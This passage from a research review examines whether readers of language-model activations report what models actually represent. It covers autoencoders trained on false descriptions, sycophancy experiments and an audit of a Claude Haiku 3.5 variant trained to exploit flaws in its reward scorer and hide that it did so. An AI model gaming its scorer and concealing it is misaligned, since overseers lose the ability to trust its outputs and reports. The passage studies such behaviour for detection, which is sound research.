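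The researchers also ran the procedure in reverse. In one experiment, the system prompt promised Claude a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description of Claude's activity so that even numbers brought a penalty, rebuilt the activity from the edited text, and added the difference to the original activity. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random change. This bears on the first condition because it is evidence that the model used the state the description referred to. It also suggests that "reward" and "penalty" in the descriptions had something like their ordinary meanings.

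Training does not require words to keep their ordinary meanings. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows this with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The describing model has to learn to write descriptions before the reconstruction stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues taught it with another AI's guesses about what a model would be thinking as it read a passage, but the replication used deliberately false descriptions. After training, the rebuilt activity accounted for 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for the ordinary version, although 99.3% of the claims in the descriptions were implausible.

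This is Newman's problem in a trained system. The model that rebuilds the activity needs only a consistent link between descriptions and activity, which false descriptions can provide if they are false in a regular way. Part of the explanation may be simpler. Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and training on only the last paragraph of each description, which dealt with that word, gave 67%. Either way, good reconstruction is poor evidence that a description is true. In the ordinary version, training reduced the share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

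Larger models do better. For Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were right, but only 24% of claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French did little to reduce the accuracy of the rebuilt activity, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. But this check can't rule out descriptions that are regularly false, because a faithful translation keeps their errors.

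Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. In an audit, agents that could read descriptions of the model's activity discovered this without access to the training data. This result is harder to interpret, for the reason Li and colleagues identified. The model that wrote the descriptions started as a copy of the audited model, so it had the same knowledge in its own weights. It might have read the information from the activity, or the activity might have prompted it to recall what it already knew.

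### Training on evaluators of different quality

In one experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct, and about half of the answers were. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and *s* points for accepting it. The value of *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt described it as the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, the researchers told the model that suggestibility was 0%, a level that had not appeared in training.

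The model then wrongly accepted the user's answer on 21.6% of all problems. A model trained without the description did so on 47.9%, so it agreed with nearly everything. This is expected given its rewards, because *s* averaged 1, so accepting a wrong answer brought as much reward as rejecting it. Results for the new method varied widely. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to follow the description, while in the other three it stayed close to its original habit of agreeing.

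Facts and users' beliefs vary independently here, and the model's answers moved towards the facts. But whenever *s* was below 1, training rewarded rejecting a wrong answer more than accepting it, and only someone who knew the correct sum could have set up that reward. Nobody could set up such a reward for a form of tampering that no evaluator understands. For one-digit addition, the answers an ideal evaluator would accept are also the correct ones. The researchers didn't examine the model's internal states, so the results don't show whether it read a stored sum or simulated a stricter evaluator.

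### Which conditions the experiments test

The table compares these studies with the exact test, which has three conditions. First, the model must use states that match the facts. Second, the report must follow those states. Third, a person's evidence or beliefs must not affect the report except through those states.

| Study | What varied separately from the facts | What it tests | What it leaves open |
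|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | The answer the model gives for Bob | Whether probes follow the truth or the output | Beliefs of the person supplying the labels |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Alice's opinion | Third condition, which the probes failed | Whether the model uses either state |
| *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* | Measurements | Part of the third condition | Which states stand for the outcome |
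| Karvonen and colleagues | What the model says about its secret | Part of the second condition | First and third conditions |
| Li and colleagues | What an observer would guess from a name | Parts of the second and third, which the reader mostly failed | First condition |
| Bauer and colleagues | Guesses from the earlier text | Part of the second condition | First and third conditions |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | What the model says about being tested | Parts of the first and second | Third condition, apart from one case |
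| *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* | The user's answer | Behaviour only | All three conditions |

None of these studies tests all three conditions on the same reader. Most deal with a single word or a yes-or-no property, which has little structure to compare. An experiment could combine their designs using facts that have an order. Suppose a model learns during training where ten invented towns lie along a railway line, while its reader learns nothing about them. Each prompt describes a traveller with a map. The model has to predict how long journeys take and where the traveller will get off, so it needs to represent both the towns' real positions and the traveller's beliefs about them.

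Experimenters would train the reader on prompts in which the map is right and test it on prompts in which the map misplaces some towns at random. They would also find the states that the model uses to predict journey times, replace the state for one town's position with the state for another's while leaving the traveller's map unchanged, and check that the predicted times change. A direct translator should then report the new position, while a reader that had learned to report the traveller's beliefs would still give the position on the map.
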